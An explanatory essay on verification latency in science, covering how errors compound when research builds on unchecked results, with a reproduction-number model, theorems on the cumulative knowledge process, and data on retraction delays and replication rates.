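# Verification latency, building speed and the compounding of research errors

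## What does it mean to build on a result before it has been checked?

Scientists build on earlier results, usually without repeating the work, and some of those results are wrong. A colleague's careful reading or an attempt to repeat the experiment can expose the errors, but checking takes time. Verification latency is the time between a result becoming available for use and a check that would expose it if it were wrong. If other researchers build on a wrong result during that time, its error can pass into their work. People disagree about whether such errors compound as research speeds up, especially where AI systems run much of it.

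In an invented example, three teams are working on small AI language models. On day 0 the first team reports that a new filter for cleaning training text raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 61 to 66 percent. The result is wrong because the filter has let copies of the test questions into the training text, and the model is partly reciting answers. A second team uses the filtered text to compare mixtures of prose and computer code, and reports on day 10 that less code is better. A third team trains on the mixture with less code and reports on day 20 how large a model is worth building. On day 25 someone searches the filtered text, finds the test questions and writes to all three teams.

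The verification latency of the first result was 25 days. It would have been the same for a sound filter, because the search would have happened on the same day and found nothing. Cycle time, the time from proposing an idea to having a result the next round of research can use, was ten days. Building speed, the rate at which researchers produce new results that rely on a given one, was one every ten days. Multiplying latency by building speed gives 2.5, which is about what the person reporting the problem would find: two finished results that rely on the filter and perhaps another that is half done. If the search had happened on day 5, the second team would have lost five days of work and nobody would have published anything that relied on the filter.

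The second and third results depend on the first, meaning that they would fail or need revision if the first were wrong. Their conclusions could still be true. Less code may also be better on clean text, but the second team cannot know that until it reruns the comparison.

### Citations that carry weight

Citation counts are a poor measure of how much later work depends on a result. Authors also cite papers to criticise them, to sketch the history of a question or to honour a pioneer, and these citations would still serve their purpose if the cited paper turned out to be wrong. Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, proposed a stricter test. They call a statement a keystone if its unreliability would threaten the argument for one of a paper's main findings, and they look for the citations that support keystones.

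Fu and Schneider tried this on a fault in a widely used chemistry protocol, a set of scripts for predicting how a molecule will appear in nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. One script gave different output on different operating systems, which sort files differently. A news headline suggested errors in more than 100 published studies. Fu and Schneider took the ten papers that the discoverers of the fault had named as affected, and judged that six were not. Three of the six had cited the protocol only for a line-fitting method that it had taken from an older source. Two had used a step that comes before the faulty script, and one had mentioned the protocol in its introduction as a past success. The other four had used the protocol to calculate the values behind their main findings. Even these were wrong only if the supplied script had been run on an affected system, and the papers did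 not include that information.

Ten papers read by one chemist are too few to give a general rate. But the case shows how much a list of citing papers can overstate the damage, and that readers may be unable to tell from the published text alone whether a paper depends on the earlier result. Dependence is easier to judge in some kinds of paper, such as systematic reviews. A systematic review pools many studies into one conclusion, so losing any of them reopens that conclusion. Fu and Schneider cite a review of vitamin K and bone fractures that needed correction after journals retracted (formally withdrew) three of its seven studies.

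How fully authors discuss a source is a rougher clue to whether they rely on it. In another study, which the Illinois News Bureau described, Schneider examined citations made to a respiratory medicine paper after it was retracted. Of those that did not mention the retraction, more than 41 percent described the paper in detail, which Schneider took as a sign that the citing authors were using it in their argument. Sorting citations by machine would take less work, but in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), language models correctly classified the purpose of citations key to a paper's argument 64.1 percent of the time, less often than for incidental mentions.

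### What each kind of check can expose

The definition of latency refers to a check that *would* expose the error, and many checks would not. If someone had examined the filter on day 3 and found nothing wrong, the latency would have been the same.

Peer review, in which experts read a report before publication, can catch a claim that goes beyond its evidence, a missing comparison or an unsuitable statistical test. But reviewers work mostly from the written report, so to catch the leaked test questions they would have had to think of asking about them and then trust the answer.

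Rerunning the code checks the computation behind the written report. It exposes mistakes in that computation and results that hold on only one machine, as with the chemistry scripts. Here it would have returned 66 percent again, because the fault was in the data, which the rerun reuses.

Replication with new data would have caught the error, because the score would have dropped on a newly written mathematics test. Replication can catch flukes and many measurement errors that a rerun would repeat, though a replicator who reuses a flawed method may well repeat the flaw. It can also cost as much as the original study, which is one reason it often happens late or never. The chemist Frances Arnold, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2018, retracted a published paper when her own laboratory could not replicate the results. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, describes the case in Scientific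 American's *The Dangers of Fast Science* (2024).

Mathematical claims can be checked by formal proof, a derivation written in a language strict enough for a computer to verify every step. This shows whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant or whether the assumptions hold for anything in the world. A proof checker can't verify an empirical claim such as the one about the filter.

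An error can come to light without a planned check when something built on it fails in use. For example, a drug may not help patients, or the third team's large model may do badly with real students. Such failures can reveal errors that no reviewer thought to look for. But they tend to come after most of the building is done, and when each of three results builds on the last, they give little indication of which one is wrong. An error that only makes a product somewhat worse than it could have been may never be noticed.

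A result can therefore pass review and rerun perfectly without having been checked for the kind of error that matters. Verification latency always depends on which kind of error is being checked for.

### Four stages of latency

In the example, one person found the fault and told everyone concerned on the same day. In published science, different people do these things, often with long waits between them. Someone notices that something looks wrong, someone establishes that it is an error, the journal issues a notice, and the notice reaches the researchers who relied on the result. Those researchers don't learn of the error until the last step, so the latency includes all four.

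*Corrections and Retractions* (2026), the summary of a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sets targets for the two middle stages. Editors should assess a concern within 4 weeks. By 12 weeks they should have published a final or interim notice or be deciding what to do, and by 25 weeks they should have resolved most cases. These periods start only when an editor learns of the concern. It is unknown how quickly journals act today, because they do not usually disclose when they first heard of a problem, as 文 (2026) noted in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a news story on the report. At the example's ten-day cycle, a journal that took the full 25 weeks would leave time for 17 further rounds of research.

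The Academies soon had to follow their own advice, when they learned that some of the report's references gave authors' first names wrongly. They delayed the release from 19 to 24 November and, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), then verified every citation. No finding depended on a first name, so no further repair was needed.

Delay at the third stage can be accidental. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who later resigned as president of Stanford University, offered corrections to papers in the journals *Cell* and *Science*. Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?* recounts that *Cell* decided no correction was necessary, while *Science* agreed to publish corrections but did not. Scientific American's *When Scientists Don’t Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow* attributes the omission at *Science*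 to an editorial error. Readers of the papers were not told of the problem, even though someone had noticed it and the author was willing to act.

The last stage is largely a problem of record-keeping. Some publishers give a retraction notice the same digital identifier as the paper it retracts, and some delete the paper's catalogue record instead of updating it. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) is a set of guidelines from NISO, an American standards organisation, meant to make such notices visible wherever the paper appears. It also covers expressions of concern, which editors can use to warn readers of a possible problem before deciding whether to retract.

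The stages don't have to happen in strict order. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism was partially retracted first and fully retracted years later. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (2020) examined the works that cited it and found that citing authors generally did not wait for the full notice before acknowledging the retraction. But the paper was notorious, and few flawed results get as much publicity.

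### The thesis and its crux

The claim that errors compound when building outruns checking rests on four premises:

1. Some results are wrong when they become available for use.
2. Researchers build on them before a check exposes the error.
3. Results that depend on a wrong result inherit its error.
4. Correcting the original later does not by itself repair the results that depend on it.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first. The second is a question of fact, with an answer that varies by field.

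Mistakes don't always cancel out as studies accumulate. In *Errors in Science*, published in Sensible Medicine, Jon Agley, Sarah Deemer and David Allison grant that random slips, such as two transposed digits, mostly do cancel in the long run. But other errors make further errors more likely, as when other teams adopt a faulty method because the first team got it published. Their main example is the belief that gardening reduces obesity. A 2023 synthesis credited school gardening with improving body mass index, citing studies some of which had not measured it or had found no change. A 2025 review then cited the synthesis as evidence of the benefit. Mistakes can cancel only when separate studies of the same question each make their own, whereas studies that build on one another's results inherit the same mistake.

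The evidence for the fourth premise is fairly direct. Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, estimates from earlier studies that only about 5 percent of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. Some of the other 95 percent will be passing mentions that need no correction. Telling authors directly achieved little more in one trial, described in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025). Researchers wrote to authors about 88 articles that cited retracted papers. They received replies about 44, and authors took corrective action on 11.

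Someone can accept all four premises and still deny that faster research is in more danger from its errors, because none of the premises concerns speed. The crux is verification latency relative to building speed, since people who agreed about this ratio would have little left to argue over. Suppose automation cuts the cycle in the example from ten days to five, while the search of the filtered text still happens on day 25. Five rounds now fit before the search, instead of 2.5. If the search also comes twice as fast, after 12.5 days, the number is 2.5 again and the acceleration has done no harm of this kind. This arithmetic holds for a single chain. Where each result has several successors, the count can grow much faster, by a formula derived in the next section. The ratio would lose its importance if no available check could expose the errors that do the damage, since quicker checking would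 then change little.

### Who has made the case

Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, made a similar argument in *When Errors Become Consensus*, an August 2026 guest post on the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Hu defines latency as the gap between the creation of an error and its correction, and argues that science corrects itself only as long as correction keeps pace with error. In the past, Hu argues, errors did less damage because they spread slowly, as reviews took time to compile and textbooks changed gradually. Now businesses that sell fake papers add flawed work faster than editors can remove it, and language models repeat claims until they look established, a condition Hu calls synthetic consensus.

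Hu's condition is weaker than it looks because it only compares rates. A literature that corrects as many errors each year as it takes in won't accumulate more of them, but each error could still stand for a decade, with ten years of work built on it. Hu's opening example also involves a prompt check. The chemist Justus von Liebig taught that protein fuels muscular work, and in 1865 he launched a meat extract on the strength of that theory. The same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet, measured what their bodies used, and found that the fuel was fat and carbohydrate. Liebig defended the theory anyway, and it continued to shape diets and research for decades, so the example supports the fourth premise better than the second. Hu's remedy fits that reading, since it consists mainly of getting corrections to spread as widely as the claims they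 correct.

Others conclude that science should slow down. Oreskes argues in Scientific American that competition pushes researchers to publish before their work is ready, and cites an estimate of more than seven million papers a year, against fewer than a million in 1980. She concedes that "rushing" has no scientific definition. Her historical cases support her argument less than they appear to. Astronomers took half a century or more to accept Copernicus, for example, which shows how slowly a correct idea can gain acceptance rather than how long a wrong one survives. An essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) focuses on incentives and argues that fifty papers that replicate are worth more to medicine than three hundred that do not. Both proposals would lower building speed, but the thesis does not require that, because shortening the latency would improve the ratio just as well.

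The opposing view is that faster research also corrects itself faster. Some support for this comes from Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), who expect in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* that a machine audit of the whole scientific record will soon be possible.

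## When do errors multiply, and when do they die out?

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak can grow if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Similarly, a research error's reproduction number is the average number of further results that inherit the error directly from one wrong result before someone withdraws that result. A simple model shows how this number depends on verification latency and building speed. The model is an illustration and does not describe any real field.

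### One number for latency and building speed

Suppose that researchers produce dependents of a given result at a steady rate, b. If the result is wrong, a share s of those dependents inherit the error, while the rest reach a correct conclusion anyway. (The team that preferred less code may have been right by luck.) After an average latency L someone exposes the wrong result, and from then on nobody builds on it. By that time it has gained b·L dependents on average, and s·b·L of them are wrong. The reproduction number is therefore

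R = s·b·L

Each of these wrong results has its own latency and passes the error on to R more. On average, one original error leads to R wrong results in the first generation, R² in the second and R³ in the third. When R is below 1, the generations shrink, and the expected total, including the original error, is 1/(1 − R). When R is above 1, the generations grow, and the lineage may never end. When R is exactly 1, every lineage still eventually dies out by chance, though this can take a very long time.

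In a field where s is 1 and each result gains one dependent every 100 days, a latency of 50 days gives an R of 0.5. The expected total is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 wrong results, counting the original. If the latency is 200 days, R is 2. Half of all lineages then grow without end, while the rest die out because someone happens to expose the first few wrong results before much rests on them.

That even chance assumes that a wrong result is as likely to be exposed on one day as on any other, however long it has stood. If every error took exactly 200 days to expose, none would be caught early, and about 80 percent of lineages would grow without end. If one wrong result in ten attracted 20 dependents and the other nine attracted none, only about 8 percent of lineages would grow without end, but those would grow in large bursts. R is 2 in all three cases, so it determines whether errors can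 multiply but not how often they do.

The same sum appears in work on AI models that write out their reasoning before answering. *FoE* (2026) treats a mistake in a reasoning trace as the root of a family of errors, because later steps reuse its result. If each error leads directly to ρ others on average, the expected size of the family with ℓ steps left is at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^ℓ. If ρ is 0.5, this bound is 1.875 with three steps left and never exceeds 2, but if ρ is 2, it reaches 2,047 with ten steps left. An early mistake therefore does more damage than a late one, and far more when ρ is above 1. The same is true of research programmes, so a high R does limited harm in one that stops after two or three rounds.

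If automation makes building 100 times faster and checking only 10 times faster, the rate b rises a hundredfold, the latency L falls to a tenth, and R rises tenfold. A field that started at R = 0.5 ends up at 5, where four in five error lineages grow without end, while a field that started at 0.05 ends up at 0.5 and its errors still die out. Whether errors multiply after the same acceleration therefore depends on a field's current R. To stay at 0.5, the first field would need checks 100 times faster, or studies designed so that only a tenth as many dependents inherit an error.

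When building and checking speed up equally, R stays the same, but errors die out sooner if R is below 1 and multiply faster if it is above 1. In the case where R is 2, the expected number of unexposed wrong results doubles about every 139 days, or about every 14 days if everything happens ten times faster.

### When nobody notices until someone catches the original

In the model so far, someone exposes each wrong result separately, including those that only inherited the error. That may be too optimistic. The team that compared mixtures of prose and code did its own work properly, so a reader who examined only that work would have found nothing wrong. In the worst case, none of the results that inherited an error are exposed until someone catches the original mistake.

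The family then grows exponentially. If each of its N members gains dependents at a rate of b per day, the family gains b·N members per day. A family that starts with one member has an expected size of e^(bt) after t days. When someone catches the original error after a latency of L days, it has e^(bL) − 1 descendants on average, again assuming that s is 1. That is about 19 when b·L is 3 and about 147 when b·L is 5.

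In the example with the contaminated training text, b·L was only 2.5, and the three teams formed a single chain. If every finished result had attracted successors at the same rate, the search on day 25 would have found about 11 dependents instead of two or three.

Uneven acceleration does more damage in this case. If building becomes 100 times faster and checking 10 times faster, b·L may go from 0.5 to 5. The expected number of descendants then grows more than 200-fold, from 0.65 to 147, whereas R rose only tenfold.

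The slowest checks matter most. Suppose b·L is 1 for half of all errors and 5 for the other half, so that its average is 3. The average number of descendants is then about 75, compared with 19 if b·L were 3 for every error, and nearly all of them come from the slow half. A field could therefore report a reassuring average latency and still suffer badly from the few errors that last.

A family of results that depend on an error cannot grow exponentially for long. The formula assumes that every new member attracts dependents as fast as the original did, but a field has only so many researchers. Growth must level off once a large part of the field is already working on consequences of the error. This limit offers little reassurance, and automation raises it by increasing the number of results a field can produce.

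The kind of check determines which of the two calculations is closer to the truth. If replication with new data can expose the inherited errors as well as the original one, there is more than one place in the family to catch the mistake.

### How a backlog lengthens latency

Latency also depends on how many results the same checkers have to handle. Suppose a field produces 50 results a day and its checkers get through 40. The backlog grows by 10 a day, so after 100 days 1,000 results are waiting. If the checkers take them in order of arrival, they need 25 days to reach the newest one, and each further day of overload adds a quarter of a day to the latency.

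Errors in a field can therefore go from dying out to multiplying even if nobody builds faster or checks more slowly. With s at 1 and one dependent every 20 days, R reaches 1 on day 80, when the wait reaches 20 days. The delay also continues after production slows. If production drops to 30 results a day after day 100, the checkers reduce the backlog by only 10 a day and need another 100 days to clear it.

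Waits grow before demand exceeds capacity, because results arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. In the standard textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and random checking times, the average number of days from a result's arrival to its completed check is 1 divided by the difference between daily capacity and daily arrivals. With a capacity of 40 a day, the average is about two and a half hours at 30 arrivals a day, one day at 39, and ten days at 39.9. Latency measured in a quiet period is therefore a poor predictor of latency after output rises by a third.

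Instead of working in order of arrival, checkers could take the newest results first. This keeps most waits short, but some older results never get checked. As long as the overload lasts, ten of every 50 results go unchecked in any order, but the checkers can choose which ten. If they start with the results that are gaining the most dependents, the same 40 checks prevent more inherited errors.

### The cumulative knowledge process

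R takes the latency as given. A more detailed model, the cumulative knowledge process, derives it from what researchers do when they build on each other's work. Mathematicians have proved when errors in this model survive and when they disappear. Results enter one at a time, and three things happen each time:

1. The author chooses a parent, an existing result to rely on, from among those that nobody has withdrawn. Popular results are likelier choices. The chance of choosing a result is proportional to one plus the number of its direct dependents still in use.
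2. With probability ε, the author makes a fresh mistake. A result is false if it contains a mistake or if any of its ancestors does.
3. With check probability p, the author checks the new result and follows its chain of parents back through k levels, the check depth. If this leads to a mistake or to a withdrawn result, the author withdraws everything on the path from there down to the new result.

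Step 3 leaves a gap. Suppose A contains a mistake, B relies on A, and both C and D rely on B. Someone builds a new result, E, on C, checks three levels back and finds the mistake in A. A, B, C and E are removed, but D stays in use even though it relies on B. D is now the top of what may be called a fragment, a group of connected false results that remain in use after the check. Someone who later builds on D can find out that B has been removed by checking two levels back, to D and then to B.

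This rule is based on the assumption that people who find an error may tell the authors along the path they followed, but don't have time to track down everyone else who relied on it, and that no central agency does this for them. Few authors act on news of a retraction, which suggests that the assumption is realistic.

The simplest version of the model starts from one mistaken result and sets ε to zero, so nobody makes a new mistake and every later result inherits the original one. The only question is whether all of these results eventually disappear. In the table, "can survive" means that the error has some chance of lasting for ever.

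| Check probability p | Check depth k | Fate of the error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6/7 | 5 or more | Always dies out |
| Up to 1/4 | Any, even unlimited | Can survive |
| Anything below 1 | 2 | Can survive |
| At least 12/(2k − 3) | Large, if p is small | May survive, but no fragment keeps a lasting share of all results |

The proof of the first row gives every false result a score. The score doubles with each level below the top of the fragment, because deeper results are harder to remove, and it rises with the number of direct dependents. An isolated false result scores 1. An unchecked newcomer that relies on it raises the total by 3, to 4. A successful check removes the top, which moves everything beneath it up at least one level and so at least halves the total. The total falls on average if p/2 is at least 3(1 − p), that is, if p is at least 6/7. In a large fragment, only some newcomers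 land close enough to the top for their checks to reach past it, and at that value of p a depth of 5 gives those newcomers enough weight.

This argument can only establish a threshold of 6/7, and the true one may be lower. For example, the proof counts a successful check of an isolated result as halving the score, when the check actually reduces the score to zero. Nobody has located the exact threshold between 1/4 and 6/7.

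An error can survive checks of unlimited depth because each check clears only one path. If authors check a quarter of new results, three-quarters enter unchecked, and on average more than half of newcomers start a new branch by building on a result that already has dependents. The proof uses a count of the separate fragments and the tips of their branches. At any check probability below 1/4, newcomers add to this count faster than checks reduce it, so there is a chance that it never returns to zero.

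Shallow checks fail for a different reason. At a depth of 2, a check reaches only the new result's parent and grandparent, so only someone who builds directly on the top of a fragment can discover that it relies on withdrawn work. If the top has a single dependent and researchers keep building further down, the fragment grows undetected. The chance that this continues for t more results shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, which makes the expected size of the fragment at discovery infinite. The discovery removes the top but leaves many results that can later become tops themselves. The reproduction number of such fragments is therefore effectively infinite, even if authors check 99 percent of new results.

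The last row is somewhat encouraging for fields that can't check often. If authors check one result in ten but go back at least 62 levels, the size of the largest fragment grows no faster than about t^0.55, where t is the number of results so far, so its share of the whole shrinks towards zero. However, this bound is only informative for enormous literatures. It contains a constant that more than doubles with every two levels of depth and exceeds 400 billion at 62 levels. As a result, the bound doesn't drop below the total number of results, and so doesn't exclude anything, until there are more than 10^25 results. The theorem also limits each fragment separately, and the fragments together make up the whole literature, because everything still in use is false in this version of the model.

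Readers found mistakes in an early version of the proofs of these theorems. The proofs did not account for the fact that the top of a fragment contains no mistake of its own, so a check must go one level further, to the withdrawn parent, to expose it. The correction changes the condition for large fragments from (2k − 1)p ≥ 6 to (2k − 3)p ≥ 6, which raises the necessary depth in the first row from 4 to 5 at a check probability of 6/7. It also changes the condition in the last row from 12/(2k − 1) to 12/(2k − 3). The general conclusions still hold, but a checking scheme designed around a depth of 4 would have had no guarantee.

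### Fresh mistakes, several parents and unreliable checks

In real research, people keep making new mistakes. In the model, if they make one in every ten results and nobody checks anything, the share of sound results falls slowly towards zero. After a million results, it is a little under half.

Frequent and deep checks prevent this for any value of ε below 1. When one new result in ten contains a fresh mistake, checking 87 percent of new results to a depth of 5 is enough. When half do, checking 92 percent is enough. The requirement rises so little because authors who check also examine their own new result and discard it if it is wrong. With 92 percent checked, only 4 in 100 new results bring a fresh mistake into the literature.

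Elimination here means that every lineage of errors ends, though new ones keep starting. The theorems also show that, at any moment, there are on average at most ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε) undetected false results in use for each sound one. That is 1.4 per 100 sound results in the first case and 8 per 100 in the second.

A 2024 generalisation of the model lets results rely on several parents, changes how authors choose them, and adds saboteurs and checks that sometimes fail. It also shows that errors can last for ever whenever p is below ε. The argument counts the places in one family of false results where a check could establish that something is wrong. These are the fresh mistakes and the results whose parents have gone. A new result in the family adds one such place if it contains a fresh mistake and nobody checks it, which has probability ε(1 − p). It removes at most one if it contains no fresh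 mistake and its author does check, which has probability p(1 − ε). The difference is ε − p, so the count tends to grow whenever mistakes are more frequent than checks. If authors check each parent separately, the comparison is between ε and p times the average number of parents.

This resembles Jason Hu's proposed condition that correction must keep pace with error. In the model, that condition is necessary but far from sufficient. The simplest version has no fresh mistakes, so any amount of checking outpaces them, yet an error can still survive when authors check a fifth of new results.

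Having several parents might seem to make matters worse, since a result is false if any one of them is. In the simplest version it helps, because an author who checks each parent separately has several chances of finding the error, and the nearest false ancestor is often closer. With two parents per result, it is enough to check each with a probability of 0.79 to a depth of 3. With four parents, a depth of 2 is enough at a probability of 0.88. (Depth is a little more generous here, because a check that reaches a result also reveals whether its parents have gone.)

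When fresh mistakes keep arriving, the proof does not show that extra parents help, but simulations suggest that they do. The simulations ran 20 times at each setting, with one, two or five parents per result and a fresh mistake in every fourth result. Each run began with a chain of 25 false results and continued for 2,000 steps. With more parents, the original error's family disappeared over a wider range of check probabilities and depths. The change from survival to disappearance looked fairly sharp, but an error that lasts 2,000 steps may still die out later.

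If a check detects a mistake only with some probability, that probability multiplies p wherever it appears. With one parent per result, a checker who misses one mistake in five can never satisfy the 6/7 condition, even by checking everything. This holds when each check is an independent attempt. The problem is harder when checkers all miss the same mistakes, because repeating their checks would not solve it.

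In the model, an adversary who inserts results, choosing their parents and whether they are false, cannot make errors persist for ever if the insertions are rare enough and honest authors check often and deeply.

### Why only the ratio matters

In the cumulative knowledge process, time advances by one step whenever a new result arrives, whether that takes a year or a second. Making research 100 times faster while keeping p and k the same therefore changes only the date on which an error disappears.

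The reproduction number gives the same answer if the people who build on a result are also the ones who check it. Suppose each of them checks all the way back with probability p. A wrong result can last only until the first of its direct dependents runs a check, and by then an average of (1 − p)/p others have built on it without checking. Building speed doesn't affect this average, because faster building brings the first check forward by the same factor. The average is at most 1 when p is at least a half. So in the simplest version, with one parent per result and unlimited depth, an error always dies out if authors check half of all new results, well below the 6/7 that the general proof needs.

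The outcome is different if checking depends on a separate group with its own capacity. If building becomes 100 times faster and the group's checks only 10 times faster, the share of new results that get checked falls to a tenth of what it was. A field that checked 90 percent of new results now checks 9 percent. At a depth of 5 or more, errors that were certain to die out can now survive. The outcome therefore depends on how fast checking grows relative to building, and the two keep pace automatically only where users do the checking.

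The model is too pessimistic in several ways. In the model, a result with a false ancestor is always false, so s is effectively 1 and nobody reaches a correct conclusion from a wrong premise. The model also leaves out errors that are discovered when a drug or product fails. Finally, nobody in the model checks everything that relied on a withdrawn result, although software could keep a list of those dependent results.

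Other features make the model too optimistic. Checks take no time, so there is never a backlog. Authors decide at random whether to check, whereas real researchers may be least inclined to check the results that everyone else trusts. This matters because popular results help in the model by attracting newcomers, whose checks then reach the top of a fragment. When authors choose parents without regard to popularity, the proof needs one more level of depth.

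The effort of checking is also missing. A check to a depth of 5 can involve six results, the new one and five ancestors. Checking six new results in seven then means about five examinations for every result produced. If examining a result takes a tenth of the work of producing one, a field would spend about half as much effort on checking as on new research. Records of earlier checks could reduce this work, since many authors would otherwise examine the same popular ancestors repeatedly. But repeated examinations also give an imperfect checker a second chance to catch an error.

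## How long do wrong results stand in human science, and what is built on them meanwhile?

Nobody has measured verification latency across science, because that would require a list of all wrong results, including those not yet discovered. But researchers can measure how long journals take to retract papers and how long other teams take to repeat a study. They can also count the papers that cite a result before and after its correction. In medicine, some have also recalculated conclusions that relied on the wrong result.

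### From publication to retraction

Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles, using a database started by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. Half of the articles were retracted within 640 days, or about 21 months. A quarter were retracted within 285 days, while another quarter stood for at least 1,387 days, or 3.8 years. The mean was 1,045 days, much longer than the median, because a minority of articles stood for many years, including one that stood for 81 years.

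The quarter of errors that stand longest can do most of the damage. In the previous section's worst case, nobody notices an inherited error until someone catches the original. If the original and each of its descendants gain one dependent a year, the error has on average about one descendant after 285 days, five after 640 days and 44 after 1,387 days.

Joëts and Mignon estimate that data problems lengthen the time to retraction by about 51 percent, and plagiarism by only 12.5 percent, compared with papers that authors or journals withdrew without a specific reason. They attribute the difference to the work of examining raw data and repeating analyses. Slow retraction is more harmful for data problems than for plagiarism, because wrong data can mislead anyone who uses them, while copied text may be accurate.

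*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found a similar median delay before retraction, about two years, for the past decade. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found that the median varied widely by publisher, from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLoS, an open-access publisher. The median was 558 days at Elsevier, the largest of the ten, and 940 days at Wiley.

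### Why the medians mislead

The fortyfold gap between engineering and biology in these figures is not a reliable measure of how quickly each field finds errors. About 98 percent of IEEE's retractions concern conference papers, and more than nine in ten of its notices give little or no information about what was wrong. The Association for Computing Machinery's median of 189 days reflects a single event, because it issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew papers from two conferences whose peer review had been compromised. Mass retractions also weigh heavily on pooled figures, since IEEE and Hindawi, a publisher that withdrew thousands of papers after an influx of fakes, account for almost half of Oppenlaender's sample.

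Errors in recent papers have had less time to be found, which makes science look as if it were correcting itself faster. Suppose that errors take five years on average to expose, regardless of when the paper was published, and that each undiscovered error has the same chance of being found on any day. Among papers published 20 years before a database closes, the errors found by then will have taken an average of 4.6 years to expose. Among papers published two years before it closes, the average will be only 0.9 years, because the slower cases are still undiscovered. Anyone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that correction had become five times faster.

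Retractions seem to be getting faster, but at least part of the trend may be an illusion, because flawed recent papers may not have been retracted yet. Palmer, in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* (2013), described a study in which the average time to retraction fell from about 50 months before 2002 to about 24 months afterwards. The researchers cautioned that some recent bad papers might not have come to light. Joëts and Mignon found that the delay was 7 percent shorter for each later year of publication, but their sample includes only papers that journals have already retracted.

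Growth in the share of papers that journals eventually retract has a similar effect. Venturini and colleagues found that this share doubles about every 5.6 years, so the retractions issued in any one year come disproportionately from recent papers. In the example with a true average of five years, this growth alone would lower the average among one year's retractions to 3.1 years.

Retractions are also an unrepresentative sample of errors, because many of them concern misconduct. Someone who invents data has reason to obstruct a check, which could make fraud slower to expose than an honest mistake. But fraud also attracts investigators, while an honest mistake may lead to a short correction notice or to nothing. It is therefore unclear whether honest errors stand for more or less time than the retraction figures suggest.

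### How long editors take to decide

Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, followed 891 papers that they had reported to editors and publishers since November 2017. By the end of April 2024, only 263 (30 percent) had received a decision. Editors settled 13 percent of cases within a year. The estimated median time to a decision was 38 months, whereas the National Academies' target is to resolve most cases within 25 weeks.

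Most cases were still open when the study ended, so the researchers estimated the median with the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which treats an open case as having lasted at least until then. This is more informative than a median of finished cases, which would leave out the slowest. Including open cases also helps explain why the editors' part alone has a median of 38 months here, while Joëts and Mignon found a median of 21 months for the whole path from publication to retraction. Their figure comes from a database of retractions, which contains no cases that are still waiting.

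The papers in this study are not typical of science, because the researchers selected them as suspicious and three-quarters came from Egypt. But most of the complaints that editors decided had substance, since 227 of the 263 decisions were retractions or expressions of concern. The difficulty of the cases doesn't fully explain the delays either, since the *European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care* settled 19 of its 24 cases and *Contraception* settled none of its 11.

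Journals may be slow to act even after a university formally finds bad data in its own researchers' papers. In 2021 the University of Maryland, Baltimore told seven journals that 11 papers from one laboratory contained duplicated, fabricated or falsified data. More than three years later, the journals had retracted two of the papers, corrected three and taken no apparent action on the other six, according to Retraction Watch's *A university's three-year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024).

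### Why retractions are rare and failed replications are common

Journals have retracted only about 0.12 percent of papers published in 2021, according to Venturini and colleagues. A far larger share of results fails to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (*Nature*, 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55 percent. The figure was 49 percent when they weighted each paper equally.

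The researchers began with a random selection of papers from 54 journals, but they could only repeat studies for which they had the money, data and expertise. Their samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. For claims that they could express as a correlation, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Between 29 and 75 percent of papers replicated, depending on which of 13 criteria the researchers used.

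A failed replication does not establish that the original was wrong. Tyner and colleagues tested only positive results, which are more likely to come from studies that happened to overestimate an effect, so some decline in effect size was to be expected. An effect may also be real but smaller than first reported, or it may depend on circumstances that have changed. For instance, someone repeating a 2009 study of American voters that used President Obama as an example must choose between Obama and the current president. *The Design of Current Replication Studies* (Hoffmann, Twardawski and colleagues, 2025) found that most replications in two branches of psychology changed several features of the original at once or didn't report them fully.

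A paper is retracted only if somebody notices a problem and persuades a journal that it invalidates the paper or involves misconduct, and a failed replication is rarely enough by itself. Some papers with accurate results are also retracted, for example for plagiarism. The 0.12 percent figure covers papers of all kinds in all fields, while the 49 percent figure covers papers with positive findings in the social and behavioural sciences.

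Together, these figures suggest that journals retract only a small fraction of wrong results, although neither figure is an error rate. If just one in ten of the papers that failed to replicate were wrong, that would still be 5 percent of the papers tested, about 40 times the share of papers that journals retract. If most wrong results are never exposed, their median latency is not 21 or 38 months, because more than half of them have no date of exposure.

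### The years before a replication

Replication can expose errors that would never lead to a retraction, but there is no good estimate of the median time it takes. Many studies never get a replication attempt, and the samples of those that do are small and come from particular fields.

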